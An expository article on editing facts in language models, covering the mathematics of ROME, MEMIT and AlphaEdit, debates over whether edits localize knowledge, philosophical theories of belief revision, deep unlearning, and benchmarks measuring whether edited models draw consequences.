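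Many other matrices would also turn *k\** into *v\**. The formula gives the one that changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by total squared error. Any disturbance to other facts is therefore the smallest, by that measure, that an exact edit to that matrix can cause.

The added matrix usually changes numbers throughout *W*, but all its rows are multiples of one another. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to work out which layer someone has edited.

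### What the edit does to other facts

The formula also gives the effect on any other key *k*. Subtracting the old output from the new one, and using the fact that *C* is symmetric, gives

$$W'k - Wk = (v^* - Wk^*)\;\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Every other key receives the target's shift multiplied by a number that measures how much it overlaps with the target key. When *C* is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, this number is the cosine of the angle between them.

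*C* is the identity in the two-fact example if the sample contains just those two keys. Suppose an edit changes the tower's value from (1, 2) to (5, 4), an intended shift of (4, 2). The matrix becomes

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 5.4 & 2.2 \\ 3.2 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now add the Louvre, with the key (1, 0), which was not in the sample.

| Subject | Key | Overlap with the tower's key | Value before | Value after |
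|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (1, 2) | (5, 4) |
| Mount Everest | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Louvre | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (3, 2) | (5.4, 3.2) |

All four numbers in the matrix have changed, but Everest's value is the same as before. The Louvre's value has shifted by (2.4, 1.2), which is 60% of the shift intended for the tower. Whether the model would now place the Louvre in Rome depends on what later layers do with that value.

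Overlap also lets an edit generalise beyond one sentence. The key for "the Eiffel Tower" varies with the words before it, so it rarely equals the average *k\**, and an edit that shifted the output for *k\** alone would fail almost everywhere. The same overlap causes side effects, because the formula does not distinguish other mentions of the tower, which should receive the shift, from mentions of the Louvre, which should not.

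### Superposition

A model could avoid side effects of this kind if every subject's key were at right angles to all the others. But a space has only as many such directions as it has dimensions, and a language model has far more facts than dimensions. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions through superposition, which uses directions that are nearly at right angles. For example, three neurons can represent three features without interference, or six with some interference.

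Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same overlap factor and measured it between 128 facts in each of 11 models, including GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. Every layer of every model had non-zero overlaps, most of them close to zero but a few very large. Larger models in the same family tended to have less overlap, so the same edit should disturb other facts less in a larger model. Small overlaps still matter over many edits, because each edit adds a shift to every key it overlaps.

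Some of the largest overlaps were between Vladimir Mayakovsky, the poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, the dissident. In the first layer of four models the factor was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a factor of 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer.

These pairs probably overlap because the names end alike, which is a simpler explanation than the one Hu and colleagues suggest, that the facts are closely related. The key comes from the last token of the name, and GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so in the first layer the feed-forward part receives that token before attention has brought in the rest of the name. If so, these overlaps reflect spelling more than how the model organises its knowledge, and an editor can avoid them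 by choosing a later layer. However, later layers have their own overlaps, which are generally greater than those in early layers by Hu and colleagues' measure.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many at once and spreads the change across several layers. For each fact, it calculates what the token's vector should be at the last of these layers. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest, with each contributing a roughly equal part of the difference. It recalculates after each layer because an edit to one layer alters the keys in all the layers above. MEMIT balances the error on the new facts against the disturbance to old ones.

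AlphaEdit replaces this balance with a constraint. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, in a matrix *K*₀, and looked for directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix *P* removes everything else from the update Δ, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The edited layer then gives the same output as before for every key in *K*₀. In practice this holds only approximately, because almost no direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its eigenvalue in *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, which measures how much the keys use it, is 0.01 or less. After 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3, AlphaEdit's success rate on the edited prompts was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

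Protecting old facts weakens an edit when their keys overlap with the target's. In the example, protecting the Louvre's key means removing the first column of the update. The Louvre's value then stays at (3, 2), but the tower's value moves by only 64% of the intended shift. Everest's value, which the original edit left alone, now moves in the opposite direction by 48% of that shift. Protecting Everest as well would leave no free direction, so the edit would do nothing. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same limit in real models, where the projection weakens an edit if the target's key has a large component in the protected directions. AlphaEdit can partly compensate with a larger update because it solves for the update after imposing the constraint.

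Real models have thousands of dimensions, so there is more room. But the projection may not be what makes AlphaEdit work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that, on Llama-3-8B at the default setting, *P* is almost the identity matrix. It removes only a few dozen directions and leaves nearly every update unchanged. Switching off the projection hardly affected the scores for success, generalisation or locality, but a separate term in AlphaEdit's objective that penalises large updates did affect them.

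When Yang and colleagues made the projection remove more directions, locality improved, but success and generalisation fell sharply. They infer that the directions old facts use also carry information that new facts need. If that is right, the space of keys does not divide neatly into used and unused parts, and editing methods can reduce interference but not eliminate it.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is

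ROME edits layers chosen by causal tracing, a method that compares three runs of the model. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's name, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third repeats the noisy run but restores the activations at one token and one layer to their values from the normal run. If the right answer becomes much more likely again, those activations carried information needed for the answer.

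Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at many layers and tokens, and it worked best at that same token in the middle layers. They took this agreement as confirmation that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers store the facts.

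Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the agreement holds for individual facts as well as on average. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20. The correlation between the strength of a fact's trace at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If an edit had to reach the place where a fact is stored, edits to layer 6 should have worked better for facts with strong traces there.

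The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the model to produce them from a noisy prompt, in case one of these tasks had more to do with storage than inserting a false fact does. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in success.

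One explanation is that each layer adds to a running total, so a large enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. They also tested only short factual prompts, on models with six billion weights or fewer. Causal tracing is still useful for measuring where information passes through the activations during a run, but it doesn't measure where a change to the weights would be most effective.

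Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a broad behaviour, answering truthfully. They used Alpaca-7B, whose attention layers contain 1,024 units called heads. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a vector to each. The method worked much less well when Wang and Veitch applied it to 16 randomly chosen heads. On its own, this result seemed to be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

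But the selection method and the edit relied on the same statistics, so the test may have favoured the selected heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for any given set of heads. Editing the selected heads this way worked about as well as training all the layers' attention outputs to be truthful, but editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads matched the full training, though none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

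An optimised edit at a random head may create a new route to the desired answer without changing whatever produced the old one. The experiment therefore shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited location stored the information, unless the best possible edits elsewhere fail. ROME's success shows that a layer can control what the model outputs about the tower, but not whether the layer originally held the fact. The experiment does not show that the tower's location could be written into any head, because a new route is easier to imagine for truthfulness than for a single fact.

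### Scattered storage and separate beliefs

Even if a network has "no specific spot" for the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris, as ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* states and many believe, it could still have a separate belief about the tower. Egan identified this gap in the argument from Network A. Something can be a distinct cause at one level of description without being a distinct part at a lower level. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though the chemical structures that make it up may form no natural unit in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel that has distributed storage but still allows a single representation to be added or deleted.

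The two-fact memory is an even simpler case. All its weights differ before and after the edit, as with Networks A and B, but only one of the two stored facts changed. Changing a single belief can therefore alter weights throughout a network, and finding out whether other beliefs changed requires checking the outputs for their keys.

The key–value memory also offers an answer to the question about Clouseau. The philosopher Andy Clark had suggested that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied that this test fails when another belief could have led to the same action. Clouseau may have used only his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. In a key–value memory, we can tell which fact was used without asking what would have happened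 otherwise. When the tower's key comes in, the stored pair for the tower supplies the whole output and the pair for Everest supplies none of it, although every number in the matrix takes part in the calculation. Ramsey and colleagues thought a distributed network could not use one fact while another stayed idle in this way.

This removes an objection to the idea that language models have separate beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do. Real keys overlap, so stored facts are separable only to a degree. The tracing results also suggest that several layers may contribute to one fact, and if so, a slice of one matrix is at most part of a belief. The memory also looks up only one subject at a time, whereas Clouseau draws an inference from several beliefs.

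The layout of storage also doesn't decide between atomism and holism about content. Atomism allows beliefs to share stored numbers, and holism allows them to be stored separately. A dictionary prints each entry separately, but most of the definitions depend on words defined elsewhere. For a graded holist, overlap in storage matters more, because it determines how far an edit disturbs the beliefs around its target.

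## What ought to change when one belief changes

The overlap between two keys predicts how much an edit to one fact will disturb another, but not whether the model's belief about the second ought to change. To judge whether an edit is too narrow or too wide, we need a standard for how a rational believer would revise their beliefs. Philosophers have developed two kinds of standards, one for beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't, and one for degrees of confidence.

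### Adding, removing and replacing beliefs

The dominant theory of all-or-nothing belief is AGM, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains it in detail. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, which already contains everything that follows logically from it. Nobody's actual beliefs are like this, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read *K* as everything the person is committed to believing. The set can change in three ways:

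- **Expansion** (*K* + *p*) adds *p* and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- **Contraction** (*K* ÷ *p*) removes *p*, along with enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows.
- **Revision** (*K* \* *p*) adds *p* and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision is a contraction followed by an expansion:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Changing the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to the belief that it is in Rome is a revision. Someone who believes that the tower is in Paris, and that nothing in Paris is in Rome, is committed to believing that the tower is not in Rome. The contraction removes that commitment by dropping the belief that the tower is in Paris. The expansion then adds the belief that it is in Rome and, because Rome is in Italy, the belief that it is in Italy.

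AGM also requires minimal change, meaning that people should give up as few beliefs as possible, and only when they have to. This makes the two aims of model editing precise. The warranted changes are those needed to keep *K* consistent and complete, and any further change is a side effect.

Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose someone believes that the tower is in Paris (*p*), that if it is in Paris then it is in France (if *p* then *q*), and that it is in France (*q*). This person can't give up *q* alone, because the other two beliefs imply it. They must also give up at least one of those two, and either is enough. If neither choice is better, AGM's standard method keeps only the beliefs that would survive both choices, so the person loses *p* and "if *p* then *q*" as well as *q*.

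Gärdenfors proposed settling such choices by entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are for explaining things and making decisions. People should give up the least entrenched beliefs first, so they should usually give up a single observation before a law of nature. In the example, the belief that anything in Paris is in France supports beliefs about every other building in the city, so most people would give up *p*. Someone with a different ranking could rationally keep *p* and give up the belief about Paris. Which other beliefs should change after an edit therefore depends on the ranking, and editors don't specify one.

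Researchers also disagree about what a minimal deletion is. In AGM, someone who removes a belief and then puts it back regains all their original beliefs. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later tells you that she did have a child, under AGM you again believe that she had a son and a daughter, which seems wrong. An alternative called severe withdrawal avoids this, but it makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, giving up the belief about the car would make her give up the one about Shakespeare, or the reverse, or both. The encyclopedia describes the search for a better rule as an open problem, so even for a perfect logician there is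 no agreed standard of locality for deletions.

### Deleting a fact that other facts imply

Developers sometimes need to delete a fact from a model, for example to comply with privacy law. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* that deleting only that fact may achieve little. Suppose a model no longer outputs that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but still outputs that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Anyone who extracts those two facts can work out the deleted one.

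They call a deletion deep if the target no longer follows from what is left. If *k* is the target, *K* the model's facts, *U* the facts removed, and *R* a fixed set of rules, then deep unlearning requires

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

where Ω is everything that the rules can derive from the remaining facts. This is contraction with one difference. The rules are never up for removal, so in effect they are the most entrenched beliefs, and only facts can go.

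There are often many ways to remove a fact, so that it can't be derived from those that remain, without deleting more than necessary. Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deriving one relationship from another. For more than half of the facts, their algorithm found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets to delete.

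They then finetuned four models on these facts and tried to delete 55 of them, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. They measured how much of a minimal set each method removed and how many other facts survived. No method reached 80% on both. The best result came from gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the target less likely. On Llama2-7b, it kept 77% of the other facts when it removed at least 80% of a minimal set. That is a lot to lose for one deletion, though the task is hard because a minimal set can contain more than ten facts. Most of the lost facts were other family relationships, and most of the biographical facts survived.

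*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) chooses which supporting facts to remove more carefully than earlier work. It used relationships from the Harry Potter books. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from their both being children of Arthur and Molly. To find chains of facts that support the target, the method prompts the model for related facts and looks for possible leads in its activations. It then removes at least one fact from every chain it has found, choosing the set in which the model has the least total confidence.

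The table shows the results for 100 targets with one unlearning method, which also trains the model on facts it should keep. The first score is 0 if the supporting chains are as strong as before and 1 if every chain is broken. The second is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answers as it did before.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers kept |
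|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the selected supporting facts | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Selecting the supporting facts worked well on Qwen but left many chains intact on Gemma. The scores for nearby answers also exclude the supporting facts, so losing the fact of who Ron's father is doesn't count as damage, even though nobody wanted to delete it for its own sake. This is fair in AGM terms, since removing the target requires some loss of this kind. But the method uses the model's confidence to choose which fact to remove, and confidence is a poor substitute for entrenchment because a model can assign high confidence to a trivial fact that supports nothing else.

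Both studies check whether the target follows from what the model retains, mostly through chains of relationships. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds other rules of inference, such as replacing one name for a person with another.

### Changing a degree of belief

Wu and colleagues treat a man's wife as the mother of his children, but she could be their stepmother. Many links between beliefs are only probable in this way, and AGM does not represent probabilities. Bayesian theories describe a person's confidence in a claim as a credence between 0 and 1 and specify how a change in one credence should affect others.

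The simplest Bayesian rule applies when someone becomes certain of the evidence. Since evidence is often uncertain, some Bayesians follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in using a more general rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes. If *P* is a person's credence before the change and *P′* is their credence afterwards, then for any claims *H* and *E*

$$P'(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P'(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P'(\neg E)$$

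Here *P*(*H* | *E*) is the person's credence in *H* on the assumption that *E* is true.

Suppose a model treats someone as either an Italian or a French citizen. It gives a probability of 0.95 that the person speaks Italian if they are Italian, and 0.05 if they are French. An edit raises its credence that the person is Italian from 0.01 to 0.99. Its credence that they speak Italian should then change as follows:

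$$\text{Before: } 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 = 0.059$$

$$\text{After: } 0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.941$$

If the model's credence stays at 0.059, the edit is too narrow. If it rises to 0.999, the edit has raised it too far, because some Italian citizens don't speak Italian. The rule also covers locality. If the model gives a 10% chance that the person is left-handed whichever passport they hold, that figure should stay at 10%.

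These results depend on the conditional probabilities, 0.95 and 0.05, staying the same after the edit, an assumption philosophers call rigidity. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that rigidity conflicts with holism about evidence, the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs.

An example from Miller (2016) shows the problem. You are on your way home and don't know whether your daughter's new bike is green, or whether you have taken drugs that distort your colour vision. At this point the two questions are unrelated. Then you see the bike, and it looks green. Now evidence that you took the drugs should make you less sure that the bike is green.

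Jeffrey's rule can't produce this new connection if you apply it only to the bike's colour. Suppose your credence that the bike is green rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and your credence that you took the drugs is 0.1. The rule keeps your credence that you took the drugs at 0.1 whether the bike is green or not, so the two claims stay independent. If you later learn that you did take the drugs, your credence that the bike is green will still be 0.9, even though you have lost your only reason for raising it.

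Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that this objection applies the rule to the wrong set of possibilities, one for which rigidity clearly fails. Assigning new credences to all four combinations of bike colour and drugs solves the problem, but you have to choose the four numbers yourself, since the rule only works out what follows from them. Gallow proposes a different updating rule for evidence whose meaning depends on background theories. This rule gives the ordinary Bayesian answer when the evidence doesn't depend on them.

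Edits raise the same difficulty because an edit supplies the new credence without a source, so we can't tell whether the conditional probabilities should stay fixed. If the model is supposed to have learned of the person's citizenship from their birth certificate, 0.95 may still be a reasonable probability that they speak Italian, but it is far too high if they recently got a passport through an Italian great-grandparent.

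### Why many edits have no single right outcome

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues list this lack of context as one of twelve problems. They group the problems by whether they involve defining the task, building tests for it, or assuming that models have editable beliefs at all.

How strongly a new fact supports a conclusion depends on background beliefs. Suppose every raven you have seen is black and there is only one object in the world you haven't seen. If it turns out to be a green apple, you can be certain that all ravens are black. If there were billions of unseen objects instead, you would learn almost nothing about ravens from the apple. Two models with different background beliefs could therefore respond differently to the same edit and both be rational. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before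 judging its answers.

A new fact can also leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The tower edit is less ambiguous because it names the new city, but it doesn't settle whether someone moved the tower to Rome or Gustave Eiffel built it there. Paris would have had the tower for its 1889 World's Fair only in the first case.

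Hase and colleagues also ask whether a model should accept every possible edit, which they call complete corrigibility. (Corrigibility more often refers to whether a system lets people change its goals.) If the Moon were made of cheese, nobody could say what else would be true about the history of the solar system. Engineers rarely need edits this strange, so this problem matters less in practice than the other two, but it makes an editor hard to test on the most entrenched beliefs.

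Even with a complete standard, no finite system could check every belief after every change. Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, argues that people can cope only by using specialised mental processes and shortcuts, which leave some inconsistencies that nobody can remove. Hase and colleagues note that an agent shouldn't spend all its effort on staying coherent. A fair standard for an edited model would therefore allow for the computation needed to work out consequences, but editing studies generally don't compare methods using equal amounts of computation.

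**Building tests.** Someone who learns that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely they think it is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Most benchmarks test inserting a falsehood, which earlier work found is easier than correcting a model's mistake. High scores may therefore overstate how well editing corrects mistakes, which is its main purpose.

**Assuming editable beliefs.** Training never requires a model to revise a belief over time, because its text and human feedback are both fixed collections. So there is no obvious reason why a few training steps that make "Rome" more likely should cause the model to revise its beliefs rationally. But finetuned models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which may be a rudimentary form of revision.

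It is also unclear which number an editor should change. A model can express 80% confidence by giving the answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing that it is 80% sure. Raising the probability to 0.95 may not change the confidence the model states in writing.

### Comparing an edited model with an exact answer

To get around some of these problems, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the right response to an edit can be calculated. They generated 204 million tokens of text from about 100,000 facts, partly taken from the database Wikidata. Some properties in this world depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

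They fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It estimates probabilities by counting sentences, and it calculates the probability of an occupation by considering every place the person might have studied:

$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{u} P(\text{job} \mid u)\,P(u)$$

This has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, with many universities *u* in place of two citizenships. An edit counts as strong new evidence, such as 1,000 more sentences saying that the person studied somewhere else.

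In one test, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The transformer learned the new place of study but didn't update her occupation. The table shows how often the transformer's answer matched the Bayesian model's across all the edits that should have changed a second fact about the same person or thing.

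| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits would look excellent on a standard test because they were perfectly reliable and had almost no effect on other subjects. But they were far too narrow when measured against the Bayesian model. The average gap between the two models' probabilities for the dependent facts grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

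The transformer was already incoherent before editing, however. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation often didn't add up to 1, and editing changed this little. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small lacks the basic logical abilities of larger ones. They also tested only one editing method, a form of finetuning that makes rank-one changes to the feed-forward layers. The experiment shows that an edit can succeed on its target and fail on nearly every probable consequence, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models. Benchmarks of multi-step consequences address that question for facts that follow with certainty from the edit.

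### Whether models revise coherently at all

If a model can't revise its beliefs coherently when given new information in a prompt, we can't attribute a bad revision entirely to the editing method. *Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024) was an early test for something like entrenchment. It gave models 1,709 observations that conflicted with general scientific facts. In one, a young amphibian lived on land instead of in water.

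When Kim and Thorne asked GPT-4 for the best explanation, it kept the general fact in 79.5% of cases, for example by pointing to the supply of food on land. When they asked it which of two statements to revise, it kept the general fact in only 15.6%. Three of the five people who answered the second kind of question kept it more than half the time. Kim and Thorne also finetuned GPT-2 on direct denials of what it had learned, and this overrode general science about as easily as ordinary facts.

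GPT-4's preference depended heavily on how the question was asked, which we wouldn't expect if it had a stable ranking of beliefs. But the second task is a doubtful test of rationality. A single real exception refutes a claim about all young amphibians, so revising that claim can be the right response. The models tested are also several generations old.

Recent models do much better on a different test of coherence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number for a model's degree of belief could predict its answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases each from screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model for 16 answers, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They estimated its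 degree of belief from some of the answers and used that estimate to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also used different thresholds when the same decision was presented as a bet instead of a medical or practical choice, but this difference almost disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

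This is good evidence that strong models have beliefs in the behavioural sense, at least about yes-or-no questions. It doesn't show that their beliefs about different questions fit together. A model could be perfectly consistent about a person's citizenship and about their languages, yet fail to connect the two.

Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift while a model reasons. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model followed. Even a perfect edit to the weights would therefore not fully determine what a model concludes on a given occasion.

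Contraction is harder for models than these results might suggest. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests what happens when someone withdraws a reason for a belief. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model picks B. The user then withdraws B's priority. The model should still pick B if B also has the highest score, and otherwise switch to the candidate who does.

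Ten open-weight models all got the first answer right. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. They often dropped a conclusion when one of its reasons was withdrawn, even though another reason still supported it. These models changed too much, which is the opposite of the failure in Hase and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps people seldom withdraw a reason unless it affects the conclusion, so models have learned to treat a withdrawal as a hint that their answer is wrong.

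Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across this task and three others. All ten models were fairly small, with 32 billion weights at most, so the strongest current models may handle withdrawals better.

Finetuning made a much larger difference. After five of the models were trained on examples from each task, their accuracy when the answer should stay the same rose by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 percentage points, depending on the task. But training on the candidate task alone improved the same measure on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points. Park and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or only learned each task's patterns.

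## Consequences that edited models fail to draw

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, and should answer "the Tiber" when someone asks which river runs through the tower's city. Researchers first systematically measured failures to draw such consequences in 2023, with the benchmarks RippleEdits and MQuAKE. In Hase and colleagues' small world, every edit to a transformer succeeded, but the model updated almost none of the facts that probably followed from it. Larger models do better when a consequence follows with certainty, but they still miss many.

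### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata. It has 4,000 edits, with an average of about 19 to 27 test questions each, depending on the set. They hand-wrote rules for 54 relations to determine which facts each edit should change. The questions fall under six criteria, illustrated here with the tower.

| Criterion | Test question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
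| Logical generalisation | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Compositionality I | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber |
| Compositionality II | Which city has the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Which city is *la Tour Eiffel* in? | Rome |
| Relation specificity | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | The same as before |
| Preservation | Who else designed the Eiffel Tower? | The same designers as before |

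Compositionality I tests a further fact about the new object, Rome. Compositionality II starts from a different subject, Gustave Eiffel, and reaches the tower through him. Preservation applies only to relations that can have several objects, so its example uses a different edit, which adds a name to the tower's designers. The first four criteria test whether an edit produces the changes it should, and the last two test for side effects.

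Half of the edits insert facts that had recently entered Wikidata. The rest replace true facts with false ones, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the target fact, and only questions for which the model already knew the underlying facts, so a model did not lose marks for facts it had never learned.

They compared ROME and MEMIT with MEND, which trains a second network to turn finetuning gradients into a small weight edit. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, averaged over the three sets of edits.

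| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Aliases were much easier, with at least 86.8% right in every test. ROME also did better on larger models. But popular subjects were harder. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

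The baseline left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, as in "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower were in Rome". This beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, and by more than 10 points on the larger GPT-NeoX. So these models could often work out the consequences of a fact when the prompt stated it. However, a model can reason from a supposition without believing it, so the baseline measures skill at inference more than belief.

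Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME, and found that the edit had usually removed the old answer without putting the right one in its place. The models kept the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. In another 31% to 45% they gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest they gave a different wrong answer.

### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts with questions that take two to four steps. It has 9,218 questions about false edits and 1,868 about real changes, such as a new prime minister. It includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately, and it counts a model as correct if it correctly answers any of three wordings of the question.

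Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the questions about false edits. Afterwards it correctly answered 8.0% with MEND, 7.4% with ROME, 7.0% with MEMIT and 1.5% with finetuning a single layer. Yet after MEMIT's edits, the model could recall every separate fact, old and new, in 91.3% of the chains. Prompting the model to write out its steps raised ROME's score to 19.9%, about half the unedited model's score.

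Zhong and colleagues did better by storing the edits outside the model. Their system, MeLLo, has the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each, and check every answer against the most relevant stored edit. With GPT-J, it scored 38.9% when it stored the edits for one question at a time and 14.2% when it stored those for 3,000 questions together.

*DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 questions in the usual test set had wrong expected answers when many edits were made at once, because an edit meant for one question changed the correct answer to another. The flaw lasted for over a year, until Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024. It does not affect scores for edits made one question at a time.

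### Results since 2023

Better prompts have helped a great deal. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts five worked examples before the question, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. On MQuAKE's false edits, Vicuna-7B scored 87.3% with these examples, 20.6% with an "Imagine that" prompt and 12.2% with ROME. The examples came from MQuAKE, so they also showed the model what the questions look like. On RippleEdits, GPT-J did no better with examples (47.5%) than with ROME (48.4%) or MEMIT (50.2%).

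Newer models still often fail to draw the consequences of weight edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) used MEMIT to make 100 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. On Qwen2.5-7B, 99 of the edits worked on the target, but the model got only 6% of the logical generalisation questions and 39% of the Compositionality I questions right. Llama-3-8B scored 19% and 45%, but on a smaller set of questions, since only 44 of its edits had worked.

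Finetuning appears to have improved much more. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% on two-step MQuAKE questions after finetuning on an edit and six paraphrases. CaKE, a 2025 method that adds practice questions written by another model, scored 75%. But in 241 of the 300 test cases, the right answer was the edit's new object, which finetuning trains the model to output. For example, the answer to "Which city has the tower named after Gustave Eiffel?" is "Rome" after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower there.

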